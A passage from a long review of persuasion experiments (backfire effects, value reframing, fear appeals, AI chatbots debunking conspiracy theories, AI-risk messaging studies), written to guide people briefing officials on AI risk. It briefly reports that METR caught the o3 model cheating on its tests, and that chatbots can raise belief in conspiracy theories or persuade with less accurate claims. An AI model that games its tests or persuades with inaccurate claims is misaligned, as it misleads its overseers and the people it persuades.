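| Minimum wage | 1,169 | Two videos for an increase, two against, one of each, or two on an unrelated point |
| Death penalty | 686 | Two research summaries, each finding that executions reduce crime, increase it, or have no clear effect |

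The second and third counts come from a later list of corrections, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which left the conclusions unchanged.

The third experiment reused materials from the 1979 death penalty study, which had measured changes in opinion by asking participants whether they had become more convinced. Guess and Coppock varied the mix of findings and compared people's answers on the same scale. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence.

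Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information participants saw, and the other was too small to distinguish from zero. The gun control experiment was a demanding test because it took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, during a heated national debate. Supporters of gun control who saw evidence that it fails became 7 or 8 percentage points less likely to favor stricter laws. Opponents who saw evidence that it works hardly changed their views, but they did not become more opposed.

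These are averages, and Guess and Coppock note that an average can hide a few people for whom the evidence backfired. They therefore checked whether opinions became more spread out, as they should if some people moved one way and some the other. The spread did not grow in the gun control or death penalty experiments. It grew in parts of the minimum wage experiment, but that could also happen if everyone moved in the same direction and some moved further.

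Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, extended the argument to 23 survey experiments, some new and some reanalyses of other researchers' work, and found no backfire in any of them. Coppock argues that when groups with very different views receive the same information, they move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them stays about the same.

In one of these experiments, people read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favor of a flat income tax. On a seven-point scale of support, Republicans recruited online moved 1.13 points toward the flat tax and Democrats moved 0.54. Coppock accepts that the strict version of the "parallel" claim, in which everyone moves equally, is false. The weaker version, in which no group moves away from the position argued for, has held up much better.

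There are some exceptions. Guess and Coppock cite two experiments in which a correction about vaccines left people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and another in which messages about climate change pushed Republicans away from the speaker's position. Vaccines are a useful comparison for AI because messages about either can frighten people. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) tried to reproduce a different vaccine study that had reported backfire, and found no sign that corrections backfired, either by making the myth more familiar or by causing fear. It used several questions to measure each outcome, whereas Nyhan and Reifler had used single questions, which are often unreliable and which earlier work had linked to apparent backfire.

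Nyhan has since concluded, in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), that backfire is extremely rare in practice and that journalists and other researchers had made far too much of the 2010 results. However, Swire-Thompson (2022) described the effect as still hotly debated, and *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review from December 2025, reports that it is uncommon but can still happen when someone repeats a false claim without clearly marking it as false. Even so, researchers have found backfire hard to produce on purpose, so a speaker has little reason to expect it from a skeptical audience.

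### What happens instead

Evidence usually moves people only a little. Coppock puts the typical effect of an article, a video or a summary of research at about five percentage points. People can move further when they have no firm opinion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about four policies that few people had thought much about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support among 1,601 Americans rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale after they read a message in favor. Every participant read a message, so there was no control group, and some of the increase may reflect people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The result still suggests that an official who has never considered AI risk may be easier to move than one who has already dismissed it.

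A shift in the right direction can also be too small to matter. Coppock gives the example of climate skeptics who think there is a 1% chance that climate change is real. They believe scientists would be 99% likely to publish a report of warming if it were real and 98% likely if it were not. By Bayes' rule, reading the report raises their belief to 1.01%. The report has not backfired, but a hundred such reports would still leave their belief below 3%.

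Much of the effect then wears off. According to Coppock, a third to a half of it remains after ten days, so a shift of five points becomes one of about two. In the one experiment that followed people for 30 days, the effect did not shrink further between day 10 and day 30. Nyhan describes a slower reversal outside the laboratory, after President Obama released the full version of his birth certificate in April 2011. More Americans at first accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had fallen back to its earlier level. Nyhan attributes reversals like this partly to politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the false claim after the correction has faded from view.

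People can also accept a fact without changing their view of the policy it seems to support. Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment shows this clearly, because it asked about both. They estimated how much people's answers would differ, on seven-point scales, between seeing two studies that found executions increase crime and two that found they reduce it:

| Group | Change in belief that the death penalty reduces crime | Change in support for the death penalty |
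|---|---|---|
| Supporters | about 1 point | 0.68 points |
| Opponents | about 1 point | 0.23 points |

Opponents learned as much from the evidence as supporters did, but their opinion of the death penalty moved only a third as far. This can be rational. Someone who opposes executions because courts sometimes convict innocent people has no reason to change their mind on learning that executions deter murder. A legislator could accept everything METR reported about o3's cheating and still oppose a licensing law because it might be expensive or badly designed.

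Some facts do change opinions about policy. Nyhan and Reifler describe two earlier experiments on welfare. In the first, people in Illinois received a set of facts about welfare programs, and their opinions on welfare policy did not change. In the second, researchers asked college students how much of the national budget went to welfare and how much should, then told them the true figure, and the students' opinions changed. The true figure had an obvious bearing on the policy because each student had already guessed the amount and stated a preferred one. The experiments also used different people and different facts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

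Listeners may also think less of the message or the person delivering it. Coppock argues that researchers have often mistaken this for backfire. Participants in these experiments regularly rate unwelcome evidence as poor but still shift their views toward it. The source-reliability model predicts much the same combination for an alarming claim. This combination may also explain why so many people feel sure they have seen backfire, since a speaker in a meeting can see a listener's irritation but not a small change in the listener's beliefs.

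The irritation may still damage trust. Nyhan notes that people who accept a correction sometimes say they distrust its source. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review of efforts against health misinformation, reports that the earlier reviews it covers found no risk of backfire, but that other researchers found fact-checks and warnings about misinformation could make people more suspicious of all information, including what was true. Most survey experiments cannot measure how this distrust harms a speaker, because participants read one message and never hear from its author again.

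### Why survey experiments miss avoidance

People who dislike a message can also avoid it. In a separate part of their experiments, Taber and Lodge let students open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source. They told the students to look at the arguments in an even-handed way so that they could explain the issue to other students. The most politically knowledgeable students still chose sources on their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Well-informed opponents of gun control, for example, typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

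Outside the laboratory, people can avoid contrary evidence almost entirely, although they may also miss it because they never come across it. In the weeks before the 2016 US election, some Americans read articles on untrustworthy websites that fact-checkers had already examined. Nyhan reports that only 3% of them also read the fact-check.

A typical survey experiment cannot detect any of this. Researchers randomly assign who reads the message, and participants have to get past it to finish the survey and collect their payment or course credit. There is good reason for this, since random assignment would lose its value if people could swap groups. Many researchers also exclude anyone who was not paying attention. Gallegos and colleagues recruited 1,725 people and excluded the 124 who failed an attention check. These experiments therefore estimate how the message affects people who read it,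 including many who would never have chosen to.

Suppose a survey experiment pays skeptics to read a report on AI risk, and their belief in the risk rises by an average of five percentage points. If only one skeptic in ten would read the report unpaid, the average change among all skeptics outside the experiment would be about half a point, or somewhat more if the willing readers were also the easiest to persuade.

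Avoidance could also reverse the ranking of two messages. In an invented example, a frightening message moves the people who finish it by eight points, and a calmer one moves them by four. If a quarter of skeptics would finish the frightening message and three quarters would finish the calmer one, the average shift among all skeptics would be two points for the frightening message and three for the calmer one. In a survey experiment that made everyone read to the end, the frightening message would look more effective.

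### A listener who can end the meeting

Coppock's flat tax experiment also included 518 policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. Republicans in this group moved 0.52 points toward the flat tax on the seven-point scale. Democrats moved 0.29 points, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. After ten days, the effects were less than half as large. These results suggest that knowing a lot about policy does not make contrary evidence backfire, even though Taber and Lodge found the most polarization among their best-informed students.

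A speaker can therefore show a skeptical official strong evidence with little risk that the evidence itself will harden the official's doubts. An official who frowns and raises objections may still have moved slightly. Because the effect fades, a briefing a few days before a decision is likely to have more effect than the same briefing two months earlier. Accepting the facts may not change the official's view of a law, so the speaker has to argue for the law separately.

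It is less clear that the official will hear the evidence at all. Survey participants have agreed to give a researcher several minutes, but an official can stop paying attention, send an assistant to the next meeting, or decide not to have one. An alarming opening could therefore fail without backfiring, because the official might believe the claim a little more and still decline to see the speaker again.

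An official also usually knows whose side a speaker is on. Coppock leaves this kind of information out of the claim about parallel movement because it can push people in opposite directions. When survey participants learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican participants usually support it more and Democratic ones support it less. An official who hears that the other party or a disliked company is behind an AI proposal may turn against it without weighing any evidence about AI, which would look like backfire to an observer.

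The experiments measure average effects, so they cannot rule out that contrary evidence will strengthen a particular person's original view. This risk matters more when briefing a single committee chair than when writing for a million readers, where a few such reactions are acceptable.

Researchers could test whether an alarming message makes people less willing to hear more. They would randomly assign people to an alarming or a moderate first message, offer everyone a second message on the same subject with no penalty for declining, and count how many in each group accept. Taber and Lodge's grid would work well for offering the second message, since it records which sources people freely choose.

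## Experiments on fitting a message to what the audience already believes

Contrary evidence rarely backfires, but it usually moves people only a few percentage points. A speaker may hope to do better by fitting the same evidence to the listener, which can be done in two quite different ways. Suppose a Republican senator doubts that an AI system could escape human control. The speaker might guess that he holds a value associated with Republicans, such as national strength, and describe the danger as a threat to American power. Or the speaker might ask why he doubts it and respond to the reason he gives. If he says that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors, the speaker could show him test results from people with no stake in those companies.

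Researchers have tested both practices, mostly on subjects other than AI, such as climate change, immigration and conspiracy theories. The evidence for answering people's reasons is stronger, but the comparison is rough because the two practices were tested in different experiments.

### Arguing from the audience's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from values the audience holds, whether or not the speaker shares them. It draws on moral foundations theory, which describes five kinds of moral concern. In surveys, liberals give more weight than conservatives to preventing harm and to fairness, and less weight to loyalty, respect for authority, and purity, the sense that some things are sacred and others disgusting.

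Feinberg and Willer (2019) reviewed research, including their own, on appealing to an audience's existing values, and judged the technique effective. They had also found that people rarely use it unprompted. When they asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with a chance at a $50 bonus for success, only 9% appealed to a conservative value. About a third contradicted one, for instance by telling readers that their religion should play no part in the law. Conservatives did no better when they wrote for liberals.

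Three of their experiments compared the usual argument for a position with a reframed one:

| Position | Audience | Usual argument | Reframed argument | Extra support from reframing, on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obamacare | Conservatives | Health coverage is a right | Uninsured people mean more disease | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | The military unites the nation | The military helps poor people get ahead | 0.52 |
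| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | All citizens deserve equal treatment | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans | 0.58 |

The marriage experiment also had a control group that read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic argument supported same-sex marriage 0.52 points more than conservatives in the control group, so the usual argument about equality had roughly no effect. The 0.52 estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 1.02 points. The "conservatives" were also not very conservative. The figures describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, and the participants leaned left. In the Obamacare experiment, that person would have scored about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant moderate.

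Later tests have been less encouraging. Most earlier environmental experiments compared a message built on conservative values with one built on liberal values, which leaves it unclear whether the conservative message helped. In *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023) gave 705 American adults either a plain environmental message or one that stressed loyalty, authority or purity. In a pilot study, about two thirds of readers correctly identified the value behind each message, so the wording was not too subtle. None of the three value-based messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in their intentions to conserve or their interest in learning more.

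Other replications have also failed. In 2016, Wolsko and colleagues reported that appeals to patriotism and duty narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives on the environment. Voit and colleagues tested such appeals again in two preregistered studies and found in 2026 that they did not bridge the gap, according to *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications. Another FORRT entry, *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, lists a failed replication of a related idea, that conservatives respond better to messages about how green the past was.

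Zhou (2016) tested frames that a political adviser might choose, using a sample of 478 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents. Each message was a paragraph that tied climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or disaster preparation, and attributed it to a fictional Republican or Democratic politician. The paragraphs tended to reduce support for climate action, especially among people who followed politics closely. But the sample was split among eight versions and a control group, so each group had only about 53 people.

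The purity frame has a better record than the others. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, compared 17 messages with the same control group in a trial of 31,324 Americans. The purity message described pollution as a stain on America's sacred natural monuments and asked participants to write about keeping them pure. It raised a combined measure of donations and promises to leave banks that fund fossil fuels. The increase was 6 percentage points overall and 7 points among Republicans, on whom most of the other messages had little effect.

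This does not show that the message worked because it fit the audience's values. If purity messages persuade because they suit conservatives, they should persuade conservatives more than liberals. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, published in 2026, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Its purity message raised concern about climate change the most, by about 2.5 points, but the effects of the messages differed little between the parties. Of 90 tests for a party difference, 12 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. Purity may simply be a good way to talk to Americans of either party about nature. It has no obvious equivalent for talking about a language model that cheats on its tests.

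Guessing a listener's values can also do harm. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) asked people what they valued most instead of inferring it from their politics. Across three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Messages that matched a person's own top value modestly increased concern about climate change and support for policies to address it. Messages that appealed to the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives. A speaker who opens with national strength because a senator is a Republican takes that risk, and would do better to find out what the senator has said he cares about.

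### Changing the remedy

Some people deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay of Duke University named this solution aversion in 2014. They showed participants a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, then asked them to evaluate a policy for dealing with it (Duke Today, 2014). When the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least as much as stated. When the policy relied on the free market, for example through new green technology, 55% did. The policy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

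People on the left react the same way when they dislike the remedy. In an experiment about violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The gap of 33 percentage points is far larger than any effect the climate megastudies found, and there are several reasons to treat it cautiously. A Republican who sees a forecast paired with a carbon tax may infer that the forecast comes from people who already wanted the tax, and reasonably trust it less. Some participants may also have used the question about temperatures to express opposition to the tax. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, tested for motivated reasoning about climate change among 4,000 American adults and found no evidence that it explained denial. Their result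 weakens the general idea that people disbelieve in warming because believing in it would have consequences they dislike, although their experiment was not a repeat of the Duke one.

The practical advice is the same whichever explanation is right. A legislator may associate alignment risk with halting AI development, and associate a halt with losing to China. If the speaker instead discusses testing models before release, the legislator can consider the risk without accepting a halt. This works only if testing is what the speaker wants. A speaker who favors a halt but mentions only testing will look devious and lose the legislator's trust once the legislator finds out, and the legislator may then reject some of the evidence they had newly accepted.

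### Fear, with and without something to do

An extinction frame is a fear appeal, a message that tries to scare people by describing what will happen if they do not act as the speaker recommends. The best-known account of such messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. In this model, listeners first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message. If it seems large, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. Listeners who believe both try to reduce the danger, while the rest try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat, or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

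Witte's model therefore predicts that a frightening message with no feasible action will harden doubt. The University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015) describes the broadest test of fear appeals, in which Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues pooled 248 samples, totaling more than 27,000 people, from experiments conducted between 1962 and 2014. Fear appeals generally worked, and Albarracín said the team could identify no circumstances in which they backfired. They worked better when the message also told people they could do something effective, as the model would predict, but they had some effect even without this. The model therefore seems to be wrong that leaving out a feasible action makes matters worse.

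Many of those experiments were about health, where a reader can book a vaccination or a screening the same day. Climate change is more like AI risk, because one person's action makes almost no difference to the outcome. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The control group read a passage of literature. One of the approaches was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

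The frightening message made people 12.1 percentage points more willing to share climate information on social media, and even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change became more willing. But it reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief was low to moderate. A speaker warning about AI could easily misread a similar reaction, because skeptics would look engaged and might repeat the warning to their colleagues while becoming less willing to vote for any policy.

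The drop in policy support is less certain than the rise in sharing. The researchers did not measure participants' beliefs before showing them the messages, so they used a statistical model to estimate who the skeptics were. People who read the frightening message also did less of a tedious task that paid for real trees. But several of the other time-consuming approaches had the same effect, and the participants may have been running out of patience.

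Two calmer approaches did better with skeptics. Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief by 2.3 points on average, and it also raised belief among people who started with little. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future, about what the writer was doing to protect the climate, raised policy support by 2.6 points on average, with gains at nearly every level of initial belief.

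In the American trial by Goldwert and colleagues, the most effective message overall described campaigns that had succeeded and told participants that joining one would make them happier. It raised a measure of public advocacy, such as signing up for a climate group's newsletter or promising to attend a march, by 10 points. Follow-up analyses suggested that it worked mainly by convincing people that acting together gets results. Legislators are better placed than the public to act on an AI warning, and those who attend briefings often ask what to do next. A speaker with no answer leaves them in the position Witte worried about, aware of a threat but not of how to act on it.

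### Stating the objection and answering it

Near the end of the Second World War, the US Army wanted its soldiers to accept that Japan might fight on long after Germany's defeat. Carl Hovland and his colleagues tested two radio programs on the subject. One gave only the reasons to expect a long war, and the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. The two-sided program was more persuasive to soldiers who had expected a short war, while the one-sided program was more persuasive to those who already expected a long one.

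Later research only partly supports the findings from the soldiers. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled about a hundred studies of two-sided messages. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that left it out, while messages that raised it without answering it were less persuasive. Both differences were small, so answering objections modestly improves a briefing, and raising them without an answer slightly weakens it.

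The admission may still help build trust. *Preregistration*, the published plan for a megastudy of ways to strengthen trust in climate scientists, cites a 2023 study by Hendriks, Janssen and Jucks in which people credited scientists with more expertise when they presented both sides. It also cites a trial in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists. The source-reliability model could explain the difference, because an unreliable speaker might well praise the audience's values but probably wouldn't volunteer the best argument against their own case.

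*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten messages. One told readers that scientists agree about human-caused warming and, according to ScienceUpFirst's summary of the trial, warned them about fake debates that make scientists seem divided. Psychologists call this inoculation, because the reader meets a weak form of the opposing argument before hearing it from someone else. The message raised belief in climate change by about 3 points, more than any other in the trial. It also lowered donations to environmental causes by about 4 points, so a change in belief is not necessarily a step toward action.

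A speaker preparing a two-sided message has to guess which objection the audience holds, but in conversation the speaker can ask. For example, a speaker might reasonably expect a skeptical legislator to suspect that warnings about AI are marketing. If the legislator is actually worried about China, spending several minutes on that suspicion leaves the worry unaddressed and may give the legislator a new doubt.

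### Conversations that start from a person's own reasons

In a trial David Broockman and Joshua Kalla published in 2016, canvassers in Miami went door to door and talked with voters for about ten minutes about discrimination against transgender people. The canvassers asked voters for their views without arguing, and invited them to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different. Other voters, chosen at random, talked about recycling instead. Voters who had talked about discrimination were less prejudiced against transgender people, and the difference lasted at least three months.

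That trial could not show which part of the conversation mattered. In three more experiments, published in 2020, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In one, about unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers used only arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them. Arguments alone had no effect, but the conversations with stories reduced hostility to immigrants for at least four months. The reduction was only 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical voter up about three places from the middle of a group of 100. Most effects in survey experiments start larger but shrink by at least half within ten days.

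In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported a much bigger effect from a different kind of conversation. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds of written chat, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20%, or roughly 17 points on a 100-point scale, and the drop had not faded two months later.

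Follow-up experiments in 2025 tested why the conversations changed people's minds. When Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, the effect disappeared. Other changes to its approach made much less difference. Another team found that the conversations worked about as well when participants believed they were talking to a human expert, so people were not just deferring to a machine. The method can also work for false conclusions, and *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that chatbots can increase belief in conspiracy theories.

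Canvassers failed to change minds with arguments alone, but the chatbot needed arguments to succeed. The difference in subject may be part of the explanation. A person's hostility to immigrants does not depend on any one fact, so no particular fact will remove it, whereas a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened and can be checked against evidence. The chatbot could also respond to the specific points each person had written, such as one about the temperature at which steel weakens, while a canvasser with a script could offer only general arguments.

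Doubts about alignment risk include both kinds. "These tests are rigged" is a claim about what happened, and a speaker who knows how METR caught o3 cheating can answer it. "Government should stay out of this" is closer to the views the canvassers discussed. The chatbot also had an easier task than any honest speaker on AI will have, because the theories it argued against were mostly false and other people had already documented why. Many objections to alignment risk are reasonable, and some have no good answer yet.

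### Whether personal tailoring adds anything

Experiments on political advertising suggest that researching each legislator in detail and writing a different message for every one would bring limited returns. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues used the results of earlier message tests to predict which advertisement would work best on each person, then compared this targeting with simpler strategies. When every advertisement was about the same policy, targeting was at least 70% more persuasive on average. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they studied, and choosing messages by several personal characteristics was no better than choosing by one. The targeting also relied on test data from large numbers of people, which nobody has for committee chairs.

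Language models can write tailored messages as well as choose them. In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people, with some messages tailored to the reader's demographic details and politics. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were no more persuasive than the untailored ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues followed this in 2025 with three much larger experiments, in which almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 different AI models. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one percentage point to its effect. Telling it to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added far more. The most persuasive versions generally made the most checkable claims, but they were also less accurate. Someone briefing a legislator should use plenty of facts and make sure they are accurate,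 because a legislator has staff who check them.

Listening to people may still help persuade them, despite these results. In the 2025 experiments, even the models without personal information replied to what participants typed, so they could answer stated objections. Conversations were about 40% to 50% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, but they also lasted longer and contained more information, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from answering people's points.

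A factual message can work well on skeptics without tailoring. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told participants how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Among 10,527 people, the message substantially corrected misperceptions about what scientists think. It was more effective for people on the right and those who distrusted climate scientists, partly because they had more to learn. This result is more encouraging than Cook and Lewandowsky's study, in which the strongest American supporters of free markets moved the other way. The message had only slight effects on belief in climate change itself and did not directly raise support for public action.

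### Making a distant risk personal

The strongest recent case for personalization comes from an experiment on a different problem, which is that many policy risks feel remote because they have never happened to the listener. Alignment risk is an extreme example. Ashkinaze and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives during a future event. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and the system used the answers to write an opening scene. Participants then continued the story for six or seven minutes, with suggestions from the system.

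One trial, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding, and each story began with a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each trial, some participants instead read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite attack |
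|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 standard deviations would put the average participant ahead of about 70% of the people who read the expert's story, and an effect of 0.10 ahead of about 54% of the comparison group. Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer, but it clearly changed policy attitudes only for satellites.

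Ashkinaze and colleagues think the results differed because people's opinions on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites, and participants' politics predicted their views on it much better. In the science funding trial, attitudes shifted among people who said they knew little about the subject, but hardly at all among the rest. If they are right, opinions about a risk that the president has publicly called a hoax are probably more like those about science funding than those about satellites, at least among officials who have already taken a side.

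The trials do not show how much the personal details contributed. The expert's story about science funding described a girl whose cancer was cured rather than a long wait for a doctor, and participants who wrote their own stories were also doing something more active than reading. The researchers measured only the immediate effects.

The participants' complaints may be as useful to a speaker as the results. In the satellite trial, more than a third of the substantive criticisms were that the events were implausible, and one participant found them "a bit too doomsday to be believable." In the science trial, people objected that no one would wait 14 months with a serious illness. Precise details help listeners picture a scenario but also give them specific things to reject. Some participants became so absorbed in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy. As Ashkinaze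 and colleagues acknowledge, the technique would also make an invented danger feel close. It can therefore leave a listener more worried than the evidence justifies.

### Values and reasons compared

The climate megastudies found that most messages, including those written around conservative values, shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 points. The conversations about conspiracy theories lowered belief by about 17 points. Much of that difference probably comes from the amount of evidence, since participants in the conversations received several pages of relevant facts, while those in a megastudy might read a few paragraphs. The beliefs and control groups also differed. A fair test would give two groups of skeptics the same number of facts about AI, with one group getting answers to its own objections and the other getting answers to someone else's.

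Even so, the evidence for answering people's reasons is more consistent than the evidence for matching their values. Taking the facts out of the conspiracy conversations removed the effect, and adding facts made political conversations more persuasive. But the purity message seems to have had a similar effect on liberals, whose values it didn't match. Solution aversion can also be read as an unspoken reason, though it looks like a matter of values. A Republican who rejects a temperature forecast because it comes with a tax is objecting to the tax, and the market-based version of the message addresses that objection.

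Asking people for their reasons can fail because they do not always give the real ones. If a chief executive calls the laboratory evidence thin but is really worried about a launch date, better evidence will not help. The people in the conspiracy experiments had little reason to hide what they thought, since they were typing anonymously to a machine and lost nothing by conceding a point. But an official who concedes a point in a meeting does so in front of staff, and may later have to defend it to a party leader or a board.

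## Experiments with AI risk messages on the public

Most of the experiments on persuasion used subjects other than AI, such as climate change or immigration. A smaller group of studies tested messages about AI on ordinary Americans, Britons and Australians. Most of these studies bear on a dispute among campaigners about how to present AI risk. Some campaigners favor the extinction frame, which leads with the possible death or permanent disempowerment of humanity. Others favor near-harm frames, which lead with damage that people can already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children.

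People who read about extinction from AI become more worried about it, yet extinction ranks last when researchers ask which AI risks would move people to act. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured and what they compared the extinction message with.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of the extinction frame say it draws attention away from harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people (1,500 British, the rest American). They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers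 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. These increases are about 7% and 6% of the scale's length, somewhat more than the 1 to 4 percentage points that *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found for its successful messages. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

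If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of AI's immediate harms. They mostly did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause them, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 |
| How likely they are, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 |
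| How likely they are, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 |
| How much they would matter, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise was statistically significant after correction. The 0.42 drop, the only result that supports the critics, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

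The main weakness is the question about AI's ability, which asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could give a high rating because they expected AI to cause the problem or only because they thought it could. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Participants could also raise their rating of one risk without lowering any other, whereas the critics' complaint is about attention, which is limited. A person might rate both kinds of risk highly and still read about only one of them. Hoes's conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more modest than the article's title. She said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

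### Fearful articles, hopeful articles and single victims

Because the five headlines all had the same tone, they cannot show whether a gentler warning would have worked as well. For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One article focused only on the danger, another emphasized promising work to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

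The fearful article raised estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% put the risk at the highest of seven levels, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest level. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which offset some of its effect.

The tone that won the most support differed between the two policies. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article produced the highest average support, but the differences among the three were too small to distinguish from chance. People who expected regulation to work were more likely to favor the agency, and the hopeful article seems to have encouraged that expectation. The fearful article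 had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development, and people who reported feeling hopeful were less supportive of the pause.

Johanna wrote only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts may explain the results. The trial also cannot show that fear itself changed opinions, because participants reported their feelings after reading, and people who already worried about AI may have felt more afraid. Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The finding that fearful warnings raise risk estimates matches Hoes and Gilardi's results, but hope's advantage in building support for regulation needs another test.

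*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable person raised it more than stories about large numbers of people. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, although a caption in one version of their write-up reverses the vividness result.

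Messages about near-term harms can describe real victims, which gives them an advantage unrelated to the strength of the evidence. A reporter can interview the parents of a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* notes that existential risks could affect billions of people but have no identifiable victim yet. A vivid story about extinction therefore has to be fiction, and listeners may discount it for that reason.

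### Arguments with and without objections

Outside experiments, people who hear the case for AI risk usually hear the case against it too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small polls from 2024, in which the research group surveyed about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again.

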